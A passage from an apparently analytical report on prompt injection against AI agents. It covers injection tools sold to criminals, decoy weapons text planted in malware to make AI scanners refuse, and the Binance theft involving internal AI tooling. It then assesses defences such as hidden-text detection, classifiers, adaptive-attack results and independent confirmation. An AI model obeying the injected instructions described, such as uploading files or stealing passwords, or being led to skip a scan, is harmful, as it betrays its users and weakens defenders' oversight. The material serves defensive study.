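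A Cybersecurity Dive story covers both AI hacking tools and prompt injection tools, because criminals sell both on underground forums. One of the hacking tools, APEX AI, takes a target's address and returns a step-by-step plan for a ransomware attack, according to the security firm Trellix. A buyer could use it against a company that has no AI, whereas the injection tools work only if the victim has an agent that reads the attacker's text.

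State groups use AI as a tool too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* summarises a February 2026 Google report on how such groups used the company's Gemini model. An Iranian group looked up official email addresses and researched possible business partners to approach its targets with a believable story. A North Korean group that usually poses as corporate recruiters profiled valuable targets. The report also covers Honestcue, malware that requests code from Gemini and runs it on the victim's computer. The attacker is the model's user in that attack, so he doesn't need prompt injection.

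Thieves may steal an AI agent's keys to get into the services it connects to, but some buyers of stolen AI credentials only want cheap use of a model. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members selling keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to other criminals. Neither kind of theft requires a model to read anything the thief has written.

### Injection tools for sale

In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint reported that criminals had begun to advertise software for prompt injection. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month, according to Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which describes four kinds of generator:

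| What the tool makes | Where it puts the text | What the agent is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | In the message, in the same colour as the background | Upload sensitive files |
| PDF | Inside the file, where a person reading the document won't see it | Send the user's spreadsheets to the attacker |
| Calendar invitation | In the meeting's agenda | Upload data to the attacker, then delete the instruction |
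| Web page | In an advertisement, for example in the description attached to an image | Take passwords from files on the computer |

Criminals have long sent calendar invitations with links to fake login pages, but the victim had to click the link. The calendar tool removes that step. Some calendars add an invitation before the user accepts it, and an agent that summarises the day's meetings will then read the agenda. The sellers probably didn't come up with the idea themselves. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* mentions a flaw, made public in January 2026, that let calendar invitations extract private data through Gemini.

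The advertising tool makes an agent more likely to read the text, because advertisements can appear on pages that agents already visit. Proofpoint says criminals are planning this but has not observed them doing it.

Proofpoint calls all of these methods experimental. It doubts that an agent would process the text in one sample PDF, given where the text is placed. A virus-scanning service found nothing wrong with that file, which is unsurprising because the file contains a sentence and no malicious code. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint had found no specific attacks that used the tools.

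An advertisement on a criminal forum shows that a seller hopes to find buyers, but not that anyone has paid or that the product works. Sellers on these forums also exaggerate. Google investigated Xanthorox, a toolkit that its makers presented as their own private AI, and found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Sophos collected many advertisements for AI-based criminal tools but did not validate any of the claims in them.

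Text in the background colour might also fail to fool a good model, since handwritten emails never worked in the MemGhost test. The comparison is rough because that test involved planting a false memory, not stealing a file. A subscriber would probably do better against weaker models.

The subscription price matters less to criminals than what they could earn by phishing people with the same emails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a subscriber sends 10,000 emails a month and makes $500 from each success. He covers the subscription if one email in about 33,000 works. But if one person in 1,000 falls for an ordinary phishing message, he already gets ten victims a month, and injection is worth the trouble only if it beats that or adds to it. Proofpoint similarly speculates that few criminals have moved to attacking AI systems because attacks on people still work so well that there is too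 little incentive to change.

That could change quickly, because one skilled seller can equip many unskilled buyers. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum members offer to hire or partner with people who know how to use AI for crime. Some who previously recruited programmers and con artists now also advertise for prompt engineers.

### Malicious packages that try to make scanners refuse

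Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made components that other people publish in public registries. A malicious package can run code on the computer of anyone who installs it, so security companies scan new packages, and some now use language models to do it.

In June 2026, attackers in three related campaigns, Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma and Hades, tried to stop AI models from finishing their scans for malware. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes how they placed text that looked like instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons in Python packages, some of them legitimate. A model trained to avoid such subjects might refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code. The security firm Socket judged that this would work on weakly designed scanners that pass the start of a file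 to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted.

The trick fits the definition of prompt injection only loosely. The model stops because the attacker's text triggers its safety training, not because it is following an order. The attacker gains no control over the scanner and cannot make it send a file or run a command.

A guide to nuclear weapons at the start of a malicious package can make the model scanning it refuse to answer. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the scanner handles a refusal. If the software records "no threat found" whenever the model doesn't name a threat, the package passes. If it holds the package for a person to check, the guide has drawn attention to the malware. Legitimate packages rarely open with such text, so a developer could hold packages after a refusal without many false alarms.

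Attackers have also tried to steal AI agents' configurations. In late August, Socket and another firm, Step Security, reported that someone had compromised a package in the main JavaScript registry in another Mini Shai-Hulud attack. The package fetched a program that searched for cloud passwords, registry passwords, GitHub secrets and agent configurations. This was ordinary theft, since the program only had to copy files. An agent's configuration may contain keys or show which services the agent can reach, but The Hacker News doesn't report what the thieves did with any configurations they took.

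In these campaigns, attackers aimed text at the defenders' models and conventional malware at the victims' agents. They had little reason to inject instructions into those agents, since their malware was already running on the developer's machine.

It isn't clear who was responsible. Zscaler linked the earlier waves to a cybercrime group called TeamPCP, but the source code of the Shai-Hulud worm leaked on 12 May, and anyone could have adapted it after that. The packages with the weapons text and the August theft both came after the leak. That summer, Australian authorities arrested two alleged TeamPCP members, men aged 21 and 23 from Western Australia. The arrests were over the package attacks, identity crime and money laundering, and a conviction would not settle who wrote the June text.

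### A Russia-aligned group uses the same trick

On 1 September 2026 The Hacker News reported that the Slovak security company ESET had found similar text in malware used against a target in Ukraine. ESET attributed the malware to UAC-0099, a group that usually attacks transport and energy organisations. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker.

The text was a comment in a malicious script, and it asked for help with a nuclear weapon. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. ESET points out that the comment has no effect on how the script runs and that the group made no attempt to hide it. A human analyst would see at once that it was a decoy.

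ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected an AI system among the target's defences. In other recent attacks, the group's malware had checked whether well-known analysis programs were running, so the comment looks like another of the group's precautions. Adding it took one line of text. The Hacker News reports no case in which the comment stopped an AI system from finding the malware.

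GuardBreaker is nonetheless a rare public example of a state-linked group writing text for a victim's AI to read. It is less certain how closely the state is involved. ESET describes UAC-0099 as "Russia-aligned", while Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* calls its members state hackers. The same article reports that the group breaks into organisations and passes suitable targets to Sandworm, which has links to Russian military intelligence. A group with that role has reason to avoid detection in the first few minutes, and the scanner's refusal would be enough for that, so the group didn't need to control the scanner.

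### What Google had not seen

Google made the most direct public statement about state groups in its February report, writing that it had "not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products" from them (quoted in TechNadu). It had seen many attempts to copy its models' abilities by questioning them at length, but those came from private companies and researchers.

The statement is limited in scope. The report covers the last quarter of 2025, so UAC-0099's script does not contradict it. "Direct attacks" on a product may also exclude a hidden instruction in an email, which attacks one user of the product. Google can also observe its own services far better than an agent that a ministry runs on another company's model.

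Still, Google had good opportunities to see such attacks. It runs one of the largest email services, and it watched several state groups closely enough to describe what they asked Gemini. One Chinese group gathered details on specific people in Pakistan and soon afterwards included similar targets in a campaign. If these groups had asked Gemini to help write injections, Google would probably have noticed some of the requests and had good reason to publish what it found. But they could have written the injections without Gemini.

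### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it, and Kim Yo-jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the accusation a "grave political provocation" (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*).

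The public evidence doesn't support describing the theft as a huge loss from prompt injection. It is still the case most likely to be recorded that way, because an internal AI tool played a part in it.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of Binance's own report. In June an engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords. By then the attackers had learned what his job was and who worked with him.

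In September they approached a second engineer, whom Binance calls Engineer B, through a recruitment site. Someone posing as a project director arranged interviews with a company that did not exist. The interviews included a video call with the company's supposed chief executive (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The interviewers then asked him to download a coding assignment, which he did on his work computer. The assignment installed malware that his security software did not recognise.

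On 20 October the attackers used the AI tool, which they reached through Engineer B's infected computer, to compromise the machines of two colleagues, one of them the wallet engineer from June. On that engineer's new computer they found a token, a digital key that allowed them to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they logged in to the other colleague's computer, used the stolen credentials and started a script that made the exchange's wallets pay out. In the first four minutes they took 233 million units of the currency XRP. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

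So the attackers hijacked the tool by first taking over the computer of someone who could use it. How they got from the tool to the two other machines is not public. They may have typed requests as Engineer B, used access the tool already had, or exploited an ordinary software flaw. They may also have planted text that the tool later processed for the two colleagues, which would be indirect prompt injection. Binance mentions only "compromised internal AI tooling", and Muncaster's account does not mention injection. The available accounts also do not establish that the tool was an agent.

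Binance may yet clarify whether the cause was a prompt injection or a problem with access. Anadolu Agency's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026) reports that the company described its findings as preliminary, promised an independent review and withheld some technical details so other attackers could not use them. It has since rebuilt the tool and the controls on who may use it. Those changes would be a natural response to a problem with access, but a careful company would probably make them after an injection too.

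Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues that the victim's AI was the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says that none of the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the over-broad permission to deploy software, required an AI model. His company sells a system that watches video calls for suspicious activity, so he has a commercial interest in this kind of fraud, but Binance's timeline supports his account.

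The attackers were already inside the company with an employee's access, so even if injection turns out to have played a part, this would differ from the outsider attacks that laboratory tests imitate. They used the tool to get from one computer to two others, and how far it could reach mattered more than how well its model resisted hostile text.

### Losses from injection

None of these cases involved a documented loss from indirect prompt injection. The Freysa contest paid out for a direct injection, and Zscaler found no sign that any agent had sent cryptocurrency to the false Python site. Proofpoint expects attacks to increase, but says that most writing on the subject so far comes from research and speculation, with few sightings of real use.

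Some people may have lost money this way without it being reported. For a loss to become public, the victim has to notice it, trace it to something an agent read, and decide to disclose it. Binance could hardly have kept quiet about $6.3 billion missing from wallets that anyone can inspect. But a shop whose agent pays a buyer $175 too much, as in the Amazon benchmark, would probably record it as an ordinary mistake, and a company that loses a few documents through an assistant may never find out.

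Small frauds and quiet thefts are therefore the most likely to be missing from the record, while an injection that emptied a large company's accounts would be hard to hide. The lack of any such case in these reports is stronger evidence against catastrophic losses than against small ones.

### How attackers differ

The attackers in these cases had very different means. The table compares three kinds of attacker. It is mostly inferred from a few cases, and individual groups will differ.

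| | Lone opportunist | Criminal group | State group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Public pages, comments and email | The same, and software packages it has compromised | The same, and the computers of chosen employees |
| Knowledge of the target | Which products are popular | Common tools and where they keep their secrets | Names, roles and colleagues |
| Patience | Days or weeks | Years of activity, but little time for any one victim | Months for a single victim |
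| Money | Hundreds of dollars | Enough to hire specialists | Enough to run many operations at once |
| Tolerance of failure | High, because an attempt costs little | High, until the police take an interest | High for theft, low for spying that has to stay secret |

Sophos provides some support for the first column. Many forum members are short of money and ask each other for help with basic set-up, and some doubt that AI is useful to them. People like this are the natural customers for a $150 subscription and the least able to tell whether it works.

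TeamPCP illustrates the second. The Hacker News dates the start of its activity to 2020 and describes its early operations as opportunistic. The stealer in the August package fits the same approach, whoever sent it. It looked for the kinds of secrets that many developers keep, which required no knowledge of any particular developer. The leak of the worm's code has since made the first two columns harder to tell apart, because a single person can now start with tools that a group built.

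If the FBI is right about the Binance attackers, they show how much effort a state will put into robbing one victim. They lost their first foothold in June and came back in September with an invented company and people to play its staff. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each of those was a separate attempt to rob it, the theft would have covered all 58 attempts at up to about $60 million each, even without the $2.85 billion in assets that were later frozen. The attempts surely cost far less than that, so a failed attempt hardly matters to an attacker of this kind.

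North Korea is unusual among states because it steals for money. The US State Department says that its cybercrime helps to finance weapons programmes. Once the cryptocurrency has moved, the thieves don't need the victim to remain unaware. An agency that wants to read a ministry's email for years needs to stay hidden, and it could lose access it already has if a user notices a clumsy injection. It can tolerate many failed attempts as long as users notice few of them.

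### Which of the five cases each attacker can carry out

In the next table, "attempted" means there is public evidence of a real attempt, whether or not it worked. All other entries are inferred from the capabilities above. Attempts by unidentified criminals are in the middle column, although a person acting alone could have made some of them.

| Test case | Lone opportunist | Criminal group | State group |
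|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's web page | Able | Attempted | Able, but poorly suited to a chosen victim |
| A stranger's email | Able | Attempted | Able, and well suited |
| An outsider's comment in a trusted service | Able | Able | Able, after learning what the target's agent reads |
| A compromised supplier | Seldom able | Attempted, with text aimed at scanners | Able |
| An instruction in memory or settings | Able only through one of the other routes | Attempted | Able |

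Attackers attempted prompt injection through web pages in the two campaigns that Zscaler described, and by email in the phishing message that Barracuda analysed. Malicious skills on ClawHub wrote entries to agents' memory files, which is evidence that attackers also target memory and settings. The AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found is further evidence of this, though nobody has identified its author.

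No entry in the last column is marked "attempted". UAC-0099's comment was meant for an AI inspecting the group's own malware, so it doesn't fit any of the five cases. It is a problem for companies that use AI to examine suspicious files, and much less so for a user whose agent sorts email.

Placing the text is only the first step, and state groups are the best equipped to do the reconnaissance that the later steps require. Google has watched such groups research email addresses, job roles and believable business contacts. An attacker would need the same information to write a message that an official's assistant takes as relevant. Google described this research as preparation for deceiving people, and there is no public evidence that any group has used it to deceive an agent.

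Criminal groups and states can both attack through a compromised supplier, but prompt injection is seldom the best use of that access, because an attacker who can change a package can usually run code. The exception is a supplier that provides an agent with only text or data.

### Two readings of the thin state record

The only publicly known prompt injection by a state is a comment in a script, meant to make a scanner refuse to analyze it. So few cases may be known because states have not needed injection, or because they have used it undetected.

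The Binance case is the best evidence that attackers haven't needed prompt injection. The company has well-funded defences and had already caught the same attackers once, yet they got back in with a fake job offer. People remain easy to deceive, and state groups have years of practice at it. Prompt injection would have meant learning a less reliable way to get the same result. Google's report fits this view, since the groups Google tracked used AI to get better at what they already did.

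This argument is weaker for spying than for theft. Some officials are careful about links and attachments, but an attack like EchoLeak doesn't need them to make a mistake. An intelligence service that knew of a similar flaw would have good reason to use it, but only rarely.

The other reading is based on how little of this activity would be discovered or disclosed. Scans of the web can't find a message sent to one mailbox, and the agent's log may contain only a search and a reply, which the user's task could explain. Investigators who find a stolen password or a malicious file may stop there without examining what the victim's assistant had read. Targets such as ministries also publish less than companies do, and even Binance has withheld details of how the attackers used its AI tool.

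The arithmetic of repeated attempts also gives a sense of how much the silence proves. If each operation has a chance d of becoming public, the chance that n independent operations all stay hidden is

(1 − d)^n

If each operation had a 5% chance of being exposed, an invented figure, 20 operations would all stay hidden about 36% of the time, and 100 operations less than 1% of the time. At that rate, the absence of known cases would be weak evidence about whether states have tried injection a few dozen times, but strong evidence against routine use. The conclusion depends on the assumed rate, since at 1% even 100 operations would all stay hidden about 37% of the time. The calculation also assumes that operations are independent, but those by one group are not really independent, because the discovery of one method can expose every use of it.

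Few prompt injection attacks by criminals and state actors are on record, probably more because attackers haven't needed the technique than because evidence of its use is missing. In the state-linked attacks that investigators have reconstructed in detail, such as the one at Binance, attackers used ordinary deception and stolen credentials for nearly every step. But that evidence comes mainly from a theft, which the victim was bound to discover. There is almost no evidence about espionage, and attackers will have more reason to use prompt injection as more officials let agents read their email.

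Better records would help show whether state groups have been using prompt injection undetected or have mostly done without it. If they have been using it all along, older cases should start to appear once investigators keep and search agents' logs after every serious break-in. If several years of such searches found only decoys like GuardBreaker, it would be reasonable to conclude that states had rarely used injection.

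## Checking documents before an agent acts on them

A company that lets an agent act on outside documents can check them for text that a human reader would not see, use a classifier to look for instructions, and confirm the documents' claims with an independent source. Hidden-text checks and classifiers are meant to keep an attacker's text from reaching the model. Confirmation can stop a fraud even after the model has read the text and treated it as true.

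### Text that a person would not see

A PDF can contain white text on a white page, and a web page can contain comments that browsers never show. Hidden text is a sensible first thing to check for, since about 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that finds hidden text whatever trick the writer used to hide it:

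1. The tool splits a document into blocks and picks out those with wording close to a list of typical injection phrases.
2. It makes an image of the small area of the page where each suspicious block should appear.
3. It runs character-recognition software on the image to find out which words a person could read there.
4. It compares the two versions. Suspicious words that are in the file but not in the image count as hidden.

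The tool found the hidden text in all 26 test documents that Murray made, which covered nine ways of hiding text. He also ran it on the papers accepted by a large machine-learning conference and reports a false-alarm rate of about 0.092%, or one in 1,100. Its weakness is that it never makes the comparison if the hidden text resembles none of the phrases on its list, which has only ten entries by default.

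A company has to run this check before it converts a file to plain text, because the conversion discards the evidence that text was hidden. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, gave Meta's PromptGuard classifier only the extracted text of their test PDFs, and it found about 25% of the attacks. Their own detector, which also used layout and fonts, found 971 of 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4.0%). The detector did worse than guessing on messages spelled out in acrostics. The same software generated all the test files, so the results may not carry over to ordinary PDFs.

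Removing suspicious formatting does not reliably stop prompt injection. *ResumeShield* (2026) reports that in a set of 104 documents for testing CV-screening software, a third of attacks still worked after the markup was stripped.

Visible text passes this check however harmful it is, because the text in the file matches the text on the page. If an attacker writes an email in ordinary black type claiming that a supplier has changed banks, the check finds nothing hidden. Attackers hide text so that people won't notice it, but they don't need to if only an agent reads the message. Even a person who reads it may see nothing wrong with a plausible request.

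### Classifiers that look for instructions

A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that screens text before the agent receives it. The harness sends the classifier each email, page or tool result, and the classifier returns a score for how much the text resembles an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the harness either drops the text or stops the task and asks a person. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text.

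In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 classifiers on harmless tool results from simulated office and customer-service tasks. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. One classifier, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

One false alarm can stop a whole task, and the risk grows with the number of tool results, just as an attacker's chances grow with repeated attempts. The office tasks needed about 3.5 results each. The classifier ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 30.1% of results, so the formula for repeated attempts predicts that about 71% of tasks would stop, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a task with 50 results would have a nearly 40% chance of being interrupted.

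Liu also measured how many attacks each classifier caught with its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. Horizon-Labs, the best on agent tasks, caught 82% of attacks in the office tasks and all of them in the customer-service tasks, but only 38% in a third test made from emails, tables and code. PIGuard caught 95% in that third test but only 2% in the office tasks. Its developers trained it on material from the same source as the third test, so its high score there is weak evidence of how well it would work inside an agent.

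*LongPIBench* (2026) also shows that false alarm rates depend heavily on the kind of text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised almost no false alarms in Liu's agent tasks, but on long documents it wrongly flagged 75% of harmless inputs in a paper-review task and 41% in a CV-screening task. Writing about security is particularly prone to false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a classifier with a nearly perfect score on its own test data blocked about a third of harmless security-related text. They chose that text to provoke mistakes, so the rate for ordinary email should be lower.

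Using a larger model as the classifier doesn't remove the trade-off between missing attacks and flagging harmless pages. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built most of its test from injections on pages that a deployed browser agent had read over the previous year. This is evidence that agents in use come across injected text, though not of how often they obey it. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but its accuracy figures imply that it missed about a fifth of the attacks, compared with under 4% for Astra. The researchers' own small classifier had the best overall score and wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of harmless pages, but it had an advantage because they had trained it on pages from the same collection.

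Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge at least a quarter of the pages. When Chen and colleagues counted refusals as alarms, its false-alarm rate on web source code rose from 6.5% to 23.6%. But if a company ignores refusals, attackers have a reason to provoke them, as the people who wrote the malicious software packages tried to do.

Screening text separately from the agent's task can still help. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. But general chat-safety filters, designed for harmful conversations, are a poor substitute for injection classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues found that two such filters reduced the attack success rate only from 58.2% to about 44% on tasks where attacks had been especially successful.

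### What happens when attackers adapt

Most of these figures come from fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

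Four of the defences were classifiers. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Classifier | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Google's Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |

The adaptive attack had up to 800 tries at each scenario and counted as successful if any of them worked, so part of the increase comes from repetition. Even without a classifier, the success rate rose from 30% to 100%. A better way to judge a classifier is to compare adaptive attacks with and without it. PIGuard cut their success rate from 100% to 71%, but it also prevented the agent from completing nearly half the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete.

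The attacking software also received the classifier's score after each try. An outsider who sends an email would not see that score, but three of the four classifiers are free to download, so an attacker can practise against them in private. Successful attacks typically took between 20 and 50 tries. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who found a working attack in every scenario.

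Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes that presented the harmful action as routine procedure. A classifier strict enough to block them would also block many real notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unskilled attackers, who wrote much of the injected text that scans have found on the web.

Results from 2026 show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on models with no classifier screening their input. Chen and colleagues found that real injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks when copied unchanged. After software revised them over as many as 64 attempts, they succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 95% against Kimi K2. The rate for Sonnet 5 was 7.9% when the attack required the agent to change something, not just give a wrong answer. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with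 Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but 66% at the largest budget.

### Why most alarms are false

A filter can be highly accurate and still useless when the attacks it should catch are rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which participants tried to attack an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of attempts fully succeeded, so a program that always predicted failure for the attacker would be more than 99% accurate without identifying a single successful attack.

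Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company receives a million emails, ten of them malicious. Its filter catches nine of the ten and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 10,009 ≈ 0.09%, or about one in 1,100

Catching the tenth malicious email would barely change the share of alerts that are real. Staff who spent a minute on each alert would need about 167 hours to find the nine attacks. Half of the alerts would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about nine in a million, which is far below the rates Chen and colleagues measured.

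The filter may still be worth having if a false alarm does little harm, for example if the agent leaves the flagged email for its owner to read. If the filter deletes flagged emails instead, the company loses 10,000 legitimate messages.

### Google's layers and Darktrace's single email

Google combines several checks in Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules that clean up web addresses, limit which tools Gemini can use in sequence and ask users to confirm some actions. Google also uses classifiers, checks by language models, and training that teaches Gemini to ignore injected instructions. When its staff learn of a new attack, they generate variants of it and retrain the classifiers. They can change the fixed rules faster because that only requires a new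 setting.

According to Gavish, Google measures the effect of a change by running simulated attacks with and without it. He gives no attack success rates or false-alarm rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the layers work. Asking the user to confirm an action is a weaker check than independent confirmation, because the user may know only what the agent has reported.

The security company Darktrace published a much smaller test in *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (Loregian, 2026). Loregian used a free email account to send one email containing hidden white text to an inbox that a customer's Gemini agent was meant to read. Darktrace's filter scored the message 93 out of 100 for abnormality and moved it to junk after detecting text written for a machine, a sender with no previous contact and suspicious references to payment.

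The filter worked, but on a single message that Loregian himself calls very basic. The agent never read the message, so nobody knows whether the agent would have obeyed it. Darktrace sells the filter and reports no false-alarm rate for it. An email from a real supplier's hijacked account would lack one of the main warning signs, an unfamiliar sender.

### Confirming the claim with an independent source

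Suppose someone emails a company in a supplier's name and asks it to pay a $40,000 invoice into a new bank account. The agent treats the email as genuine and prepares the payment. The company's payment software holds the money because the account number doesn't match the one on file. A clerk then calls the supplier, using the telephone number in the original contract, not one from the email, and asks whether the account has changed. If the supplier says no, the clerk cancels the payment.

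The call stops the fraud even though the email deceived the model, because the supplier's answer doesn't depend on anything the model read. The attacker would also have to deceive the supplier or take over its telephone line. In an invented example, if the email deceives the model 90% of the time and the call fails to expose the fraud 2% of the time, the attack succeeds 1.8% of the time, assuming the two failures are independent.

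The protection depends on keeping the hold outside the model's control. If the model decides when a call is necessary, an attacker can get it to skip the call or report one that never happened. The agent must also not be able to edit the stored phone number or account details. The clerk has to make the call, because a criminal can easily phone the company and pose as the supplier.

The closest measurements are of Progent, software that checks an agent's permissions outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a standard attack succeeded against it 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%, so adapting the attack did not make it more successful. But the researchers tried only one adaptive attack, written by hand, and a long automated search like that of Nasr and colleagues might find a more successful one.

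Some claims can be confirmed without a telephone call. In the Amazon refund case, software could compare the buyer's claim with the order record and refuse to pay more than $899.99. A bank's record can show whether a payment described in an email has arrived. In Zscaler's tests, no model accepted the false DeBank site when it could compare that site with the real one.

The work of confirming actions depends on how many risky ones the agent proposes, not on how much it reads. If the million emails in the earlier example led the agent to propose 200 changes of bank details (also an invented figure), staff would make 200 calls instead of reviewing 10,009 alerts. They would still need to make those calls if digital signatures proved where the emails came from, because an attacker may have taken over the supplier's own systems.

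Confirmation only helps when the attack depends on a claim that someone can check. EchoLeak didn't depend on one, because its email only had to make Copilot send out data. In the missed-deadline scenario, the harm came from an omission in the agent's summary, so there was no proposed action to hold.

### The checks in the five test cases

These judgements are inferred from the evidence above:

| Test case | Looking for hidden text | Classifier | Independent confirmation |
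|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's web page | Catches much of what people have published so far | Catches copied phrases, but many harmless pages also contain instructions | Stops a false payment request if someone checks with the real company |
| A stranger's email | Catches white text, but not a plausible request | Catches crude attacks, with many false alarms because of the volume | Stops payment fraud, but not the theft of documents |
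| An outsider's comment in a trusted service | Of little use when the comment is visible | Weak, because genuine comments also suggest commands | Helps if a developer reproduces the fault before running a suggested repair |
| A compromised supplier | Of little use against normal-looking documents | Weak, because tool descriptions normally contain instructions | Works if the attacker doesn't also control the source used to confirm |
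| An instruction in memory or settings | Has to happen before the agent saves the text | Weak, because settings files consist of instructions | Works if the user approves the exact wording before the agent saves it |

In the agentjacking case, a developer could confirm the reported fault by running the program, but doing so would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

The user is usually the right independent source for checking memory, because only the user knows whether a stored preference is genuine. The harness has to request the user's approval and show the exact text. The agent's own account of what it saved is not enough, as the MemGhost attacks showed.

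## Cryptographic signing of documents, tools and instructions

An agent that reads an email usually cannot reliably tell who wrote it, and a digital signature can provide part of that information. Signatures already protect most email, websites and much software, and several companies want to use them for agents' instructions and payments. They are good at exposing forgeries but do much less against prompt injection, because many of the attacks described so far did not require the attacker to forge anything.

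### What a valid signature proves

A signer has two linked keys, a private key that he keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing and checking take three steps:

1. The signer's software computes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes.
2. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which travels with the content.
3. The recipient's software computes the hash again from the content it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches.

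To sign content m, the signer computes s = Sign(private key, H(m)), where H is a hash function. The recipient accepts the content only if Verify(public key, H(m), s) is true. Altering m changes H(m), so the check fails, and an attacker without the private key can't make a new signature that passes.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the content is true or harmless, or that the signer is entitled to give the agent orders. A swindler can sign a false invoice with his own key. A signature made with a stolen key also passes the check, and someone can resend an old signed message undetected unless the signed content includes a date or serial number.

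### Email, websites and media

Under the email standard DKIM, the sender's mail server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature using a public key from the sender's domain records. Gmail and Yahoo have required DKIM from bulk senders since 2024. A related standard, DMARC, lets domain owners ask other servers to reject mail that falsely shows their domain as the sender.

Email authentication standards make it hard to forge an email from a supplier's real address. But a stranger who writes from his own account passes the check, because his provider signs the message. EchoLeak needed only an email from an outsider, who didn't have to impersonate anyone. An attacker can also register a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter and correctly sign mail sent from it.

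Websites identify themselves with certificates, which certificate authorities issue to anyone who can show control of a domain. Nearly all popular sites have one, and a new site can get one free within minutes. A certificate authenticates the connection but does not sign the page itself, so an agent that saves the page's text to memory keeps no proof of where the text came from.

For images, video and documents, the C2PA standard attaches a signed record of who made a file and how they edited it. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Adobe adopted version 2.1 in 2024. It also points out that C2PA labels what AI systems produce and does not stop injected text from entering them. A photograph with a valid signature can still contain visible written instructions.

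Nobody appears to have published a test of whether DKIM, certificates or C2PA lowers the success rate of prompt injection. A case from December 2026 gives some idea of how much a certificate helps when the trusted site itself writes the instructions.

### Alibaba Cloud's instructions to agents

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a developer had let a coding agent query his Alibaba Cloud account for about an hour through the company's official command-line tool. In the night before 1 December, requests about computing, databases, billing and user identity began to fail, and some returned a 7,153-byte block of English text addressed to the agent.

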